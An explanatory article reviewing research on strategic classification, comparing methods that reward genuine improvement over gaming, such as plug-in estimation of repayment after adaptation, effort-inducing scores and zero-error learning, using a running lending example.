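*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that requiring a proxy never to reverse the order is too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a weaker test from Laidlaw and colleagues for proxies that correlate with the true objective. The option that scores best on the proxy must do at least as well on the true objective as some reference option. A lender could use its current rule as the reference. If that is the middle row, the constructive adaptation risk passes when λ is below 2,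 because it selects the strictest rule, which leaves the error at 0.4 and increases saving. When λ is above 2, it fails because it selects the rule with the lowest bar, which has more error and less saving than the current rule.

Chen and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether the proxies rank rules correctly, because the reported "deployment error" and "improvement rate" are calculated from the same hypothetical responses as the proxies. For example, they built a synthetic dataset in which the feature M₁ had no effect on the outcome, then deliberately miscategorised it as improvable. The improvement rate of an ordinary logistic regression rose from 12% to 37%. That method ignores how features are categorised, so most of the increase probably came from the measure rather than a change in the classifier.

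Medical researchers have a more demanding standard for surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for later outcomes such as survival. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain that it is not enough for the two to go together in individual patients. Across several randomised trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate must also predict its effect on the final outcome. They contrast two surrogates in breast cancer:

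- Patients with no detectable tumour left after drug treatment before surgery had less than half the rate of later events such as relapse. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, treatments' effects on this measure explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on those events.
- Survival without a return of the disease did much better as a surrogate for overall survival. In 8 trials with 21,480 patients, effects on it explained 85% of the variation, after the researchers excluded one outlying trial.

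A lender could run an equivalent test by assigning several rules to randomly chosen groups of applicants and checking whether the rules that score better on the proxies also produce more people who can repay. It would also have to lend to a random sample of the people each rule rejects. Finding that applicants who pass the improvement test repay more often than those who fail would prove little, because that is true for both lenders in the example above.

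How well a proxy tracks true qualification may also change over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival. Treatment effects on it explained 98% of the variation in survival effects across 10 trials, but 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that a surrogate can weaken as more treatments become available after doctors have measured it. A lender that began offering repayment help to borrowers in difficulty might likewise find that its old comparison of rules no longer held.

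## Estimating qualification after people adapt

With Chen and colleagues' proxies, the lender doesn't need to estimate the qualification function η, but it could instead estimate η directly. It would fit a model of repayment to its old records, predict the features each applicant will have after adapting, and use the model to estimate her chance of repaying with those features. This is called a plug-in estimate because the lender uses the fitted function, η̂, as if it were η. Shrivastava and colleagues built a training method on this idea and proved a limit on its error.

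### What the method assumes

The method assumes that qualification follows a single increasing index:

η(x) = g(w*·x)

Here w* is a list of non-negative weights, and g is a continuous function that never falls as its input rises. Logistic regression has this form. Under this assumption, raising a feature never makes anyone less likely to repay, and the best ordinary classifier is a linear rule that accepts people when g is at least 1/2.

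Because costs are one-sided and linear, anyone who adapts changes only the feature with the highest wⱼ/αⱼ, its weight divided by the cost of raising it by one unit.

The method also assumes covariate shift for every feature, so η must stay valid when people deliberately change any of them. The designer therefore does not have to sort features into improvable and manipulable ones. Shrivastava and colleagues consider this an advantage because the knowledge needed to sort them is often unavailable.

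Even without the sorting, the method still requires a causal estimate of how often people would repay if they acquired certain features. Suppose a logistic regression gives the applicant with $6,000 saved and a profile rated 2 a 30% chance of repaying, and would give her 50% if she had either another $2,000 or another three profile points. The method treats the two changes as equally valuable. But if good profiles merely reflect steady work, polishing hers leaves her chance at 30%. Among borrowers like her who polished their profiles, the lender would expect half to default, but 70% would.

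Góis and colleagues analysed this problem in a model where hidden circumstances affect both repayment and a non-causal feature such as the profile. Part of a classifier's loss after adaptation is what they call transfer error, which arises when the model that best fitted the old data no longer fits best. They proved that the best model using only causal features has no transfer error, but found no upper limit on transfer error for a model that also uses the profile. Their measure, cross-entropy loss, penalises confident mistakes without limit, unlike an error rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Leaving out the profile discards some information about the hidden circumstances, but only a limited amount.

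Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, documented a similar breakdown in subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. Lenders changed their behaviour because, as they sold more loans to investors, they had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics investors saw, even if other information pointed to a weaker borrower. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security as an example of such information. The same reported features therefore came to indicate a different risk of default.

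A lender that knows applicants can manipulate their profiles could evaluate η̂ with each applicant's profile at its original value. The applicant who polishes her profile would then stay at 30%. But the lender would have to sort the features after all, and this approach helps with savings only if no hidden factor explains why savers repay.

### The chance of becoming qualified

Suppose 100 applicants each have a 30% chance of repaying, which rises to 50% after they adapt. At first, 30 would repay and 70 would not. After adapting, 50 would repay. If the original 30 can still repay, the other 20 must come from the 70 who were unqualified. An unqualified applicant's chance of becoming qualified is therefore 20/70, or about 0.286.

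In general, let p be that chance. The people who repay after adapting are those who would have repaid anyway and those who became able to:

η(x′) = η(x) + (1 − η(x)) × p

Solving for p gives

p = (η(x′) − η(x)) / (1 − η(x))

The formula assumes that adapting never makes a qualified person unqualified. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) studies when data can determine quantities like this one. If there is no such harm and no hidden factors distort the comparison, the data give a single value. If some people may be harmed, that value is only a lower limit. In the example, if 10 of the original 30 lost the ability to repay, 30 of the other 70 must have gained it, and p would be 0.43.

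This uncertainty doesn't change the average training loss. Among people with the same original features, that loss depends only on how many repay after adapting, which is 50 out of 100 in both cases.

### The training algorithm

The method, translated into the notation used here, works as follows:

1. Fit η̂ to one part of the old records, then keep it fixed. Use the other records for training.
2. For the current weights, find the feature with the highest wⱼ/αⱼ. Compute the strategic shift, s = 2 × max(wⱼ/αⱼ).
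3. Move every rejected applicant whose gap is at most s to the threshold by raising that feature. Leave everyone else unchanged.
4. Set q, the probability that the applicant will repay after adapting. If she repaid in the records, q is 1. Otherwise, q is p, calculated with η̂.
5. Compute the shifted score m = w·x + s, using the original features. The rule accepts the applicant after she adapts exactly when m is at least zero.
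6. Compute the loss q × max(0, 1 − m) + (1 − q) × max(0, 1 + m).
7. Adjust the weights to reduce the average loss, set any negative feature weight to zero, and return to step 2. After each pass through the data, compute the loss on separate validation records. Keep the version with the lowest validation loss.

Both parts of the loss are hinge losses. The first penalises a low score for someone who will repay, and the second penalises a high score for someone who won't.

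Suppose the records show that the applicant with $6,000 defaulted. Under weights of 0.95 on savings and 0.3 on the profile, with the one-sided costs of 0.8 and 0.3, the shift is 2.375. If her score is 1.9 below the threshold, she saves another $2,000, and her shifted score is 0.475. Her q is 0.286, so her loss is 0.286 × 0.525 + 0.714 × 1.475, or 1.20. With fixed labels, q would be 0 and the loss would be 1.48, so the method still penalises the rule for accepting her, but less than fixed labels would.

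For shifted scores between −1 and 1, the loss simplifies to 1 + (1 − 2q)m. Raising m therefore reduces the loss if q is above 1/2 and increases it if q is below 1/2. Since q equals η̂(x′) on average if η̂ is correct, training tends to accept people who are more likely than not to repay after adapting.

Training also accounts for how the weights affect q. For someone the rule will accept, a higher q means a lower loss. This gives the lender some reason to require more saving from people who will comply, but only because doing so reduces mistakes. The objective contains nothing like λ, so a lender that values improvement for its own sake cannot ask for more of it.

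With these costs, applicants switch from saving to polishing when the profile's weight exceeds three eighths of the weight on savings. Their predicted chances of repaying can jump at that point, and so can the loss. The gradient doesn't capture this jump because Shrivastava and colleagues hold the choice of feature fixed each time they calculate it. Keeping the version with the lowest validation loss offers some protection.

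### What the error bound covers

Shrivastava and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained rule satisfies

improvement-aware error ≤ L + c(1 + C)√(D/n) + (1 + C)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) + 4Cε

The terms on the right are as follows:

- L is the average loss on the n records used for training and validation. The hinge loss is never smaller than the error it replaces, but it can be much larger. The applicant above contributes 1.20, although one person can account for at most one mistake.
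- The second term allows for a rule that fits peculiarities of those records. D measures how flexible the method is and is below 12(d + 1) for d features. C limits the size of the shifted score, and c is a constant that the theorem does not specify.
- The third term allows for an unlucky sample. It grows if the designer wants more confidence, which means a smaller δ.
- The last term allows for error in η̂. Here ε is its largest error at any features people could present, including features that nobody had in the old records.

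The factor of 4C comes from two steps. Calculating q uses η̂ at both the old and the new features, so the average q for people with the same features can be wrong by up to 2ε. The two hinge losses differ by at most 2C, so an error of 2ε in q changes the loss by at most 4Cε.

The second and third terms halve when n quadruples, but the last does not depend on n. If C is 3 and η̂ is never wrong by more than 0.05, the last term alone is 0.6. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing where errors come from than for predicting the error rate.

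Collecting more records for η̂ reduces ε at the same rate, but only under further conditions. The features must vary independently enough for the regression to distinguish their effects, which the lender can check in its old records. The single-index form must hold at every set of features people could reach, and the designer must use the right g. If the form is wrong, η̂ will converge to the wrong function however many records the lender has.

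Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, separated these two kinds of error for a broader class of methods. In their procedure, the designer deploys a range of randomly chosen rules, fits a model of how the population responds, and selects the rule that does best according to the model. They proved that the selected rule's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

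More data reduces statistical error but does not remove misspecification error, which arises because the model cannot represent what people really do. For example, assume that the loss is between 0 and 1, a tenth of people behave unpredictably, and the fitted model describes everyone else correctly. Misspecification then adds at most 0.4 to the bound.

Lin and Zrnic argue that an imperfect model can be better than none. One model-free method avoids misspecification, but for a rule with five adjustable weights it needs about 64 times as much data to halve its error bound. The plug-in method, which uses a model, needs about four times as much to halve its statistical error. Unlike Shrivastava and colleagues, Lin and Zrnic collect data after people have responded to real rules, and such data can show that polished profiles do not lead to repayment.

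### Where the best threshold lies

Suppose a lender judges applicants only by their savings, and the chance of repaying is 50% at $8,000 and rises by 10 percentage points with each extra $1,000. Saving $1,000 costs 0.8, so people will save up to $2,500 more to be accepted. A lender that ignores adaptation would set the threshold at $8,000, while one that treats all extra saving as gaming would add $2,500 and set it at $10,500.

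Shrivastava and colleagues state that the threshold with the lowest improvement-aware error lies between these two. To see why, consider raising a threshold t slightly, when people will close a gap of up to r:

change in error per $1,000 = (density at t − r) × [η(t − r) + η(t) − 1] − (slope of η at t) × (share who adapt)

The density is the share of people per $1,000 of savings. The first part covers people who now give up. The lender used to accept them once they had saved up to t, and was wrong with probability 1 − η(t). Now it rejects them, and is wrong with probability η(t − r). The second part is the benefit from everyone else who adapts, because they must save a little more.

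At or below $8,000, both parts favour a higher threshold. The people who give up are more likely than not to default either way, and the others become better borrowers. The best threshold is therefore never below the ordinary one. Above $8,000, the loss from rejecting people who would have repaid after saving grows until it outweighs the benefit of the extra saving. If each extra $1,000 of savings is a third less common among applicants than the last, the best threshold is just over $10,000.

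The upper limit does not always hold. If applicants are spread evenly across levels of savings, the best threshold in this example is exactly $10,500. If they all have about $9,500, the best threshold is above $10,500. A threshold of $10,500 leads them all to save up to that amount, and 25% default. Everyone can still reach a threshold of $11,500, and only 15% then default. The more applicants there are just above the ordinary threshold, the more the lender gains by making all of them save. The published proof of the upper limit contains an error. It replaces a factor with a smaller one and treats the result as smaller too, but the factor multiplies a negative number, so the result is larger.

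### A fallback when η is hard to learn

A lender may not trust its estimate of η enough to train on it. Shrivastava and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and for any number of features, the best strategic rule has an improvement-aware error no higher than the best ordinary rule's. The table shows why, using the same chances of repaying.

| Savings now | Under a threshold of $8,000 | Chance of a mistake | Under a threshold of $10,500 | Chance of a mistake |
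| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 | Rejected | 20% | Rejected | 20% |
| $7,000 | Saves $1,000, accepted | 50% | Rejected | 40% |
| $9,000 | Accepted | 40% | Saves $1,500, accepted | 25% |
| $11,000 | Accepted | 20% | Accepted | 20% |

The stricter rule turns away the person with $7,000, who would still have had at most a 50% chance of repaying after saving, and leads the person with $9,000 to become a safer borrower. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) uses similar reasoning. If someone is able and willing to change to accepted features at which she is more likely to succeed, the designer does better by refusing her at her current ones.

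The proof assumes that η stays valid after people adapt, but the conclusion holds even if saving isn't fully effective. If saving had no effect, the ordinary rule would be wrong 60% of the time about the person with $7,000, and the stricter rule 40% of the time. Both would be wrong 40% of the time about the person with $9,000. The fallback is therefore safer than the plug-in method in this respect, but it still requires the lender to find the best ordinary rule and to know people's costs.

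The theorem does not show that the strategic rule comes close to the best improvement-aware rule. It also leaves out the cost to applicants, such as the $1,500 that the person with $9,000 must now save.

### Results on five datasets

Shrivastava and colleagues tested their method on four real datasets and a synthetic one. Adult and ACS Income concern whether people earn more than $50,000, HELOC concerns credit risk, and Law School concerns passing the bar exam. They used 45% of each dataset to fit η̂ by logistic regression, another 45% to train the classifiers, and 5% each for validation and testing. They kept only numerical features and reversed the sign of any that lowered the chance of a good outcome.

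They compared their method with an ordinary linear classifier, a strategic method by Levanon and Rosenfeld that assumes fixed labels, and a neural network based on Attias and colleagues' work on learning with improvements. The table gives the improvement-aware error on the test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Strategic | Plug-in | Attias and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 62.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 17.9% |
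| HELOC | 38.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% | 25.7% |
| Law School | 5.3% | 30.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| ACS Income | 40.6% | 19.5% | 6.4% | 36.1% |
| Synthetic | 36.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% | 8.1% |

The plug-in method had the lowest error on every dataset except Adult, where the strategic method did slightly better. The strategic method still led on Adult when the researchers averaged over three training runs, with 15.5% error against 15.9%.

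On HELOC, the plug-in rule led 92 of the 486 people in the test set to adapt, and 47 of them became qualified in the simulation. The strategic rule led 44 to adapt, and 17 of them became qualified. On ACS Income, the ordinary rule led the most people to adapt (4,091), but only 1,330 of them became qualified. The plug-in rule led 2,640 to adapt, and 2,310 of them became qualified.

On Law School, the strategic method's error was nearly six times that of the ordinary classifier. This is consistent with the fallback theorem, because the theorem compares the best possible rules and the experiment compared trained ones. The strategic method also assumed a different cost of changing features from the one the simulated people faced. About 90% of the people in this dataset passed the exam, so without adjustment both the ordinary and the strategic method accepted everyone, with an error of 9.1%. When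 the researchers gave the rarer failures more weight to prevent this, the strategic method's error rose to 30.1%. This result is therefore a poor guide to how well a strategic rule can perform.

### The same estimate trains and judges the rule

None of the real datasets records what happened after people adapted to these classifiers, so Shrivastava and colleagues simulated the new labels. People with a positive label kept it, while those with a negative label who adapted received a positive one with probability p, calculated from the same η̂ that the plug-in method used in training.

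The tests on the real datasets therefore cannot reveal errors in η̂. If η̂ wrongly implied that polishing a profile raises the chance of repaying from 30% to 50%, the method would train on that mistake and the test labels would repeat it. The comparison also favours the plug-in method, because only that method learned its weights from the function that generated the test labels. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement rates are not an independent test of their assumption about η. The results show that the algorithm does well at the task η̂ defines, but not that real people would improve.

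The true η is known only for the synthetic data. With 9,000 records, the estimation error was tiny. η̂ was off by 0.006 on average, and the trained rule's expected error was 6.28% when computed with η̂ and 6.30% with the true η. But the researchers generated the outcomes from a logistic formula and assumed that it still applied after people changed their features. The test therefore doesn't show what happens if outcomes don't follow a logistic formula, or if the formula changes when people adapt.

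Some of the features in the real data make the causal assumption doubtful. On HELOC, the most influential feature in η̂ is an external estimate of the applicant's risk, with a standardised weight of 0.81 against 0.23 for the next. Such an estimate can predict repayment well without causing it. On Adult and ACS Income, the simulated people could raise their age to gain acceptance. Older people in these data do earn more, but real people cannot change their age at will.

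### Features that are rare in the old data

Even if every feature is causal, η̂ may be unreliable for the feature values people have after adapting. Suppose it overestimates the chance of repaying by 10 percentage points in some range of savings. If 2% of past applicants were in that range, this adds only 0.2 points to the average prediction error, and the lender might never notice. If the new threshold brings 30% of applicants into that range, it adds 3 points. Training can make this worse because it selects rules under which η̂ predicts large improvements, and some of those predictions will be large only because η̂ is wrong.

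Shrivastava and colleagues found an error of this kind. On Adult and ACS Income, the logistic regression overestimated the chance of a high income for people over 60 and for those working more than 60 hours a week. A logistic curve keeps rising with age and hours, but the actual share of high earners did not rise as fast. On average across each dataset, the predictions were still within 3 percentage points of the actual rates.

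The single-index form allows η̂ to make predictions beyond the old data. If it holds everywhere, the weights learned from past applicants also apply to features nobody had before. Shrivastava and colleagues say that data from before deployment cannot be used to test whether the form holds everywhere.

The experiments ruled out any change that took a feature above its highest value in the data used to fit η̂. This prevents extreme predictions for one feature at a time, but it can still allow combinations of features that nobody in the data had. For example, past applicants may include people with $20,000 in savings and people with very poor profiles, but nobody with both. Before deploying a rule, a lender can list the combinations that applicants are likely to reach and count how many past applicants had similar ones. If there are few, the lender could fit a more flexible model and compare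 its predictions for those combinations with η̂'s. A large disagreement would mean that the prediction depends more on the chosen formula than on the records.

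## Other objectives that give credit for improvement

The constructive adaptation risk and the plug-in method both start with a classifier's mistakes and then allow for how people adapt. Other researchers have pursued different goals, such as encouraging one particular kind of effort, raising the average quality of the population or never accepting anyone unqualified. These goals can lead to different rules for the same applicants, and each requires the designer to know something different.

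### Inducing a chosen kind of effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan model actions as well as features. An agent has a fixed budget of effort and divides it among several actions. The designer sees only the features that result:

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …)

Here xⱼ is the effort the agent puts into action j, αⱼᵢ is how much each unit of that effort contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function that allows for diminishing returns. The designer combines the features into a score, and the agent divides her effort to maximise it.

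In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both grades, while cheating raises only the test grade and copying answers raises only the homework grade. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. With no diminishing returns, an hour of each action adds the following to the final grade:

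| Weight on test and homework | Studying | Cheating | Copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 0% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% and 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Cheating raises either grade alone faster than studying does. But studying raises both grades, so it is the best use of the student's time if neither grade's weight is more than two thirds.

Balancing the weights does not always work. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each grade, a student could get the same grades from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying and have 20 minutes left over, so no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile. To check whether suitable weights exist, the teacher divides the points from an hour of studying by the points from an hour of cheating, does the same for copying, and adds the two ratios. The sum has to be at least 1. It is 4/3 in the first case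 and 2/3 in the second.

Kleinberg and Raghavan extended this test to any number of actions and features. The designer looks for a mix of other actions that would produce features at least as good with less effort. If such a mix exists, no rule that rewards higher feature values can induce the desired action. If none exists, a weighted sum of the features can induce that action, so a more complicated rule has no advantage for this purpose. The agent's budget and the rate at which returns diminish affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

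This may give a lender a reason to keep the profile in its rule. Suppose steady work raises an applicant's savings and also gives her something to put on her profile. Faking either one would be easier than working, since she could borrow from a relative or polish the profile, but a rule that rewards both might make steady work her best option, since it improves both. Dropping the profile could then increase gaming.

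The method requires the designer to know every α and assumes that these values are the same for all agents. It is designed for graded scores, where each extra point benefits the agent. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules work for yes-or-no decisions.

When a designer approves of several actions, finding the rule that induces as many of them as possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Averaging two good rules can also produce a bad one. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, two sets of weights each lead agents to put all their effort into approved actions, but the average of the two leads them to put some into an unapproved one.

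### Raising average quality

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, choose the rule that maximises the population's average true quality after everyone adapts. They assume that quality is a weighted sum of features, w*·x, and that the designer knows w* but can see only some of the features. They also assume that changing any feature by one unit takes the same effort.

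If the reward rises steadily with the score, as a discount on insurance might, the best rule gives each visible feature its true weight and ignores the rest. The designer does not need to know anything about the population. For a yes-or-no decision, the population matters because only people just below the threshold respond. With w and w* scaled to length 1,

average gain in quality = (w·w*) × (average distance people move)

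The first factor is the gain in quality from each unit of movement. The second includes people who do not move, who count as zero.

A lending version of one of their examples shows how much the two kinds of rule can differ. Suppose the ability to repay depends equally on savings, hours of budgeting lessons and a third feature that the lender cannot see. Nobody has taken any lessons yet, and savings vary evenly over a range 20 times as wide as the furthest anyone will move. If the lender weights savings and lessons equally, only about 7% of applicants are close enough to the threshold to respond, and on average they move half the maximum distance. If it scores only lessons and sets the threshold at the maximum distance, everyone moves that far. Each unit of movement then raises the ability to repay by less (0.58 instead of 0.82), but the average gain across all applicants is 20 times as large.

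The second rule would be useless for choosing borrowers, since it accepts everyone. Haghtalab and colleagues' objective does not penalise this, because it measures the quality of the whole population, not the accuracy of the decisions. They suggest further work on maximising the quality of accepted people. Their own objective is better suited to a public body that wants safer drivers or healthier citizens than to a lender that loses money on bad loans.

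This objective also differs from counting the people who could qualify by improving. Of the three thresholds compared earlier for five applicants, that count would select the lowest. If every extra $1,000 saved is equally useful, this objective would instead select the strictest, because that threshold led to the most saving.

Finding the best yes-or-no rule is difficult because the designer has to find a direction and threshold with many people just below it. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that a search tool can find such crowded regions and that the features contain some random noise. Their algorithm then achieves at least a quarter of the best possible gain, minus a small error. For each possible value of w·w*, it proceeds roughly as follows:

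1. Find the rule with the most people within reach of its threshold.
2. If at least half of them are in the further half of that range, keep the threshold. Half the people then move at least half the maximum distance, which is a quarter of the most movement possible.
3. Otherwise, raise the threshold by half the maximum distance. The people who were close are now in the further half, so the same calculation applies.

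The algorithm then picks the rule with the largest gain. The designer can do all this with records from before anyone adapted, but only because the method assumes w* is known. Designers can learn which features raise outcomes when rewarded by experimenting with different rules, as Shavit and colleagues do.

### Predictions that are safe to act on

People may also use a prediction as advice. Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues (2020), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, give the example of a model of heart attack risk in which drinking alcohol lowers the predicted risk. The model could be accurate, but a doctor who relied on it might recommend a daily glass of red wine without good evidence that it helps. Models with different weights often predict about equally well, so the designer can look for one that also gives good advice.

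Their method, lookahead regularisation, adds a penalty for bad advice to the training objective. It predicts a numerical outcome y, where higher is better, and assumes that people move their changeable features a fixed step in the direction that raises the prediction h fastest. If this takes someone from x to x′, the designer minimises the sum over everyone of

(h(x) − y)² + λ·max(0, y − ℓ(x′))

where ℓ(x′) is the lower end of an interval that should contain her new outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a borrower's current outcome is 5. One model would lead her to features where the interval runs from 4.5 to 9.5, and another to features where it runs from 5.2 to 6.8. The first interval has the higher midpoint, but it adds a penalty of 0.5λ because she might end up worse off. The second adds nothing.

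The designer fits a separate model to estimate these intervals. If h were used to evaluate its own advice, training could make it predict large gains at features where there are few records to test those predictions against. A third model gives more weight to old records whose features resemble people's new ones. Training updates the three models in turn.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested lookahead regularisation on wine and diabetes data, with simulated responses and outcomes. When only some characteristics of a wine could change, following an ordinary model improved about 40% of the wines. Lookahead regularisation raised this to up to 100%, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the diabetes data, the ordinary model gave a noisy blood measurement little weight because it added little to the predictions. Lookahead regularisation gave it more weight, and following the model then improved more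 patients' outcomes.

In a simulation with a single feature, the outcome rose to a peak and then fell, and most of the data lay on one side of the peak. With small steps, an ordinary model was good enough. With larger steps, it led people to feature values with poor outcomes, and lookahead regularisation corrected this. With very large steps, both methods failed because people ended up too far from the data for the intervals to be reliable.

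The objective measures prediction error on people's original features, so it does not make the model accurate after they adapt. The penalty falls to zero once people are unlikely to end up worse off, so it gives no credit for further improvement. The greatest risk for a lender is that the method, like the plug-in method, assumes covariate shift for every feature, including the profile. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that the method could make things worse if their assumptions fail.

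### When people want a correct decision

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, question the assumption that everyone wants a positive decision. In their model, people maximise

u(x′, z) − c(x, x′)

where z is something they know and the system does not, and u is the benefit they believe they will get. If u rewards acceptance, this is the standard model. If it rewards mistakes, people are adversaries. If it rewards correct predictions, as for someone who wants good recommendations from a shop, people and the system want the same thing.

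They call a problem incentive-aligned if some classifier makes no more mistakes after people adapt than the best classifier would make if nobody adapted. As written, this definition also covers ordinary gaming, because a lender whose applicants all have the same costs can raise its threshold by the amount they inflate their scores and make the same decisions as before. Adaptation helps only if the error falls below that of the best classifier without adaptation.

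That could happen in lending if applicants who expected to default preferred to be turned down, perhaps because a default would cost them more than the loan was worth. Here z would be an applicant's own guess about whether she can repay. If these guesses were accurate enough, publishing the rule would help the lender, because applicants would use what they know to correct the rule's mistakes. But labels stay fixed in this model, so publishing the rule would improve the lender's decisions without making applicants any more likely to repay.

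The paper also explains why a designer should not feed adapted features into a standard training method. Suppose that acceptance is worth 2, changing any feature by one unit costs 1 and w has length 1. Two qualified applicants score −0.1 and −1.9. Both move exactly to the threshold, so the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), is 1 for each of them, even though a slightly stricter rule would put acceptance out of the second applicant's reach. Levanon and Rosenfeld's strategic hinge loss instead uses the original score plus the strategic shift of 2, which gives losses of 0 and 0.9. Shrivastava and colleagues' plug-in method uses shifted scores in the same way.

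Levanon and Rosenfeld tested aligned incentives on ratings of 300 coats by 290 people. They simulated users who adjusted their profiles so that the system's predictions fitted their own past experiences. The strategic hinge loss improved accuracy by up to 6.4% over the standard hinge loss when each user had 24 past experiences, and most of that gain was there with 12.

### Zero error when people can improve

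In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how many records a designer needs if people can genuinely improve by a limited amount. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework for studying how much data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. In ordinary learning, more data brings the error closer to zero but almost never eliminates it, whereas Attias and colleagues found that the error can reach zero when people can improve.

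Suppose a single feature is uniform on [0, 1], people are qualified at 0.60 or above, and anyone can improve by up to 0.05. The designer does not know the true threshold, so they set the cut-off at the smallest value among the qualified people in their records, which cannot be below 0.60. If the cut-off is 0.63, someone at 0.61 is already qualified and improves to 0.63 to be accepted. Someone at 0.59 also improves to 0.63 and becomes qualified. Every decision is correct, because everyone who can reach the cut-off ends up qualified, and the people who cannot, those below 0.58, are unqualified.

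The same holds for any cut-off from 0.60 to 0.65, so the designer needs only one record in that interval. Each record has a 5% chance of falling there. The chance that none of 59 records falls there is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so with 59 records the designer achieves zero error with about 95% confidence. If people could improve by 0.10, 29 records would be enough.

The table gives the error rate for several cut-offs, assuming people who move stop exactly at the cut-off. The last column shows how many people become qualified when improvement is possible.

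| Cut-off | Error if nobody adapts | Error if people improve | Error if people only game | Newly qualified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 | 2% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.63 | 3% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.65 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.68 | 8% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

When people can improve, it is safer to set a cut-off slightly too high than slightly too low, because the higher one does not reduce accuracy, while the lower one attracts people who stop improving before they are qualified.

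If people could only game the classifier, the designer would have no such margin for error. A cut-off of 0.63 would accept people who started at 0.58 and were still unqualified. Only a cut-off of exactly 0.65 would give zero error, and setting it would require knowing both the true threshold and how far people can move. Adding any safety margin would turn away qualified people, and the extra effort it demanded from others would not make them more qualified. With 59 records, the smallest-value rule would misclassify about 3.5% of people on average.

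A classifier can also have zero error without leading anyone to improve. Cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.65 are equally accurate when improvement is possible, but 5% of people become qualified under the first and none under the second. Attias and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which counts unqualified people who could have become qualified but had no accepted features within reach. In a model where people can move only between neighbouring points on a network, they show how many records are enough to reduce both this measure and the error to zero.

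#### Which rules a designer can learn this way

The smallest-value method extends to several features. Suppose the true rule accepts people whose savings and income each fall within some range. The designer takes the narrowest ranges that contain every qualified person in the records. These lie inside the true ranges, so everyone the designer accepts is qualified. Attias and colleagues proved that this approach works for any family of rules that is not too flexible and in which the overlap of any two rules is also a rule in the family.

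It can fail for other families. In one example, the true rule accepts the middle half of a scale except for a single point, and the records will almost certainly not include that point. People in the middle cannot move, but people outside it can move anywhere, and in the worst case they all move to that point. No amount of data can then guarantee an expected error below 25%.

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* gives the exact conditions for a designer who must choose a rule from a given family without knowing in advance how people can improve. Whenever the records include at least one unqualified person, the family must contain a smallest rule that fits the records, meaning that every other rule that fits them accepts everyone this one accepts. The family must also satisfy a standard limit on its flexibility.

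The paper also deals with incorrect labels, which can make the smallest-value method fail. If 5% of the labels in the threshold example were wrong, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the 59 records showed an unqualified person as qualified. The cut-off would then be too low, perhaps by a lot. For linear rules, the paper gives methods that still reach the lowest error any classifier could achieve, if the noise is limited and the features follow a suitable distribution. It also considers people who arrive one at a time, perhaps in the order that causes the most mistakes. In this setting, a cautious version of weighted majority voting among candidate rules makes close to the fewest mistakes possible in the network model.

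Attias and colleagues trained cautious classifiers by penalising wrongful acceptances more heavily, then tested them on three real datasets and a synthetic one. These classifiers often started with more errors than standard ones, but their errors fell faster as simulated people improved. Penalising wrongful acceptances worked better than training normally and then accepting only people with a predicted probability above 90%. As in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, a fitted model determined who was qualified after improving, so the results are weak evidence about real people.

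### When people can both improve and game

The zero-error results assume that every change is genuine. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. In its main model, the designer publishes criteria chosen from a list and accepts anyone who meets at least one of them. Each agent chooses the published criterion she can meet with the least effort. The designer aims to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified.

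Suppose a lender is considering four criteria. The table shows what each would cost four applicants to meet and whether they would repay after meeting it. A dash means that meeting the criterion would cost the applicant more than the loan is worth to them.

| Applicant | High balance on one day | Good profile | Budgeting course | A year of saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.3, defaults | 0.5, defaults | – | 1.4, repays |
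| B | – | 0.9, defaults | 0.6, repays | – |
| C | – | 0.4, repays | – | – |
| D | – | 0.7, repays | – | – |

The algorithm starts with every criterion and removes any that attracts someone who would default:

1. With all four criteria available, A borrows money for a day to raise her balance. The lender removes that criterion.
2. A now polishes her profile instead, so the lender removes the profile too.
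3. A saves for a year and B takes the course. Both will repay, so the algorithm stops.

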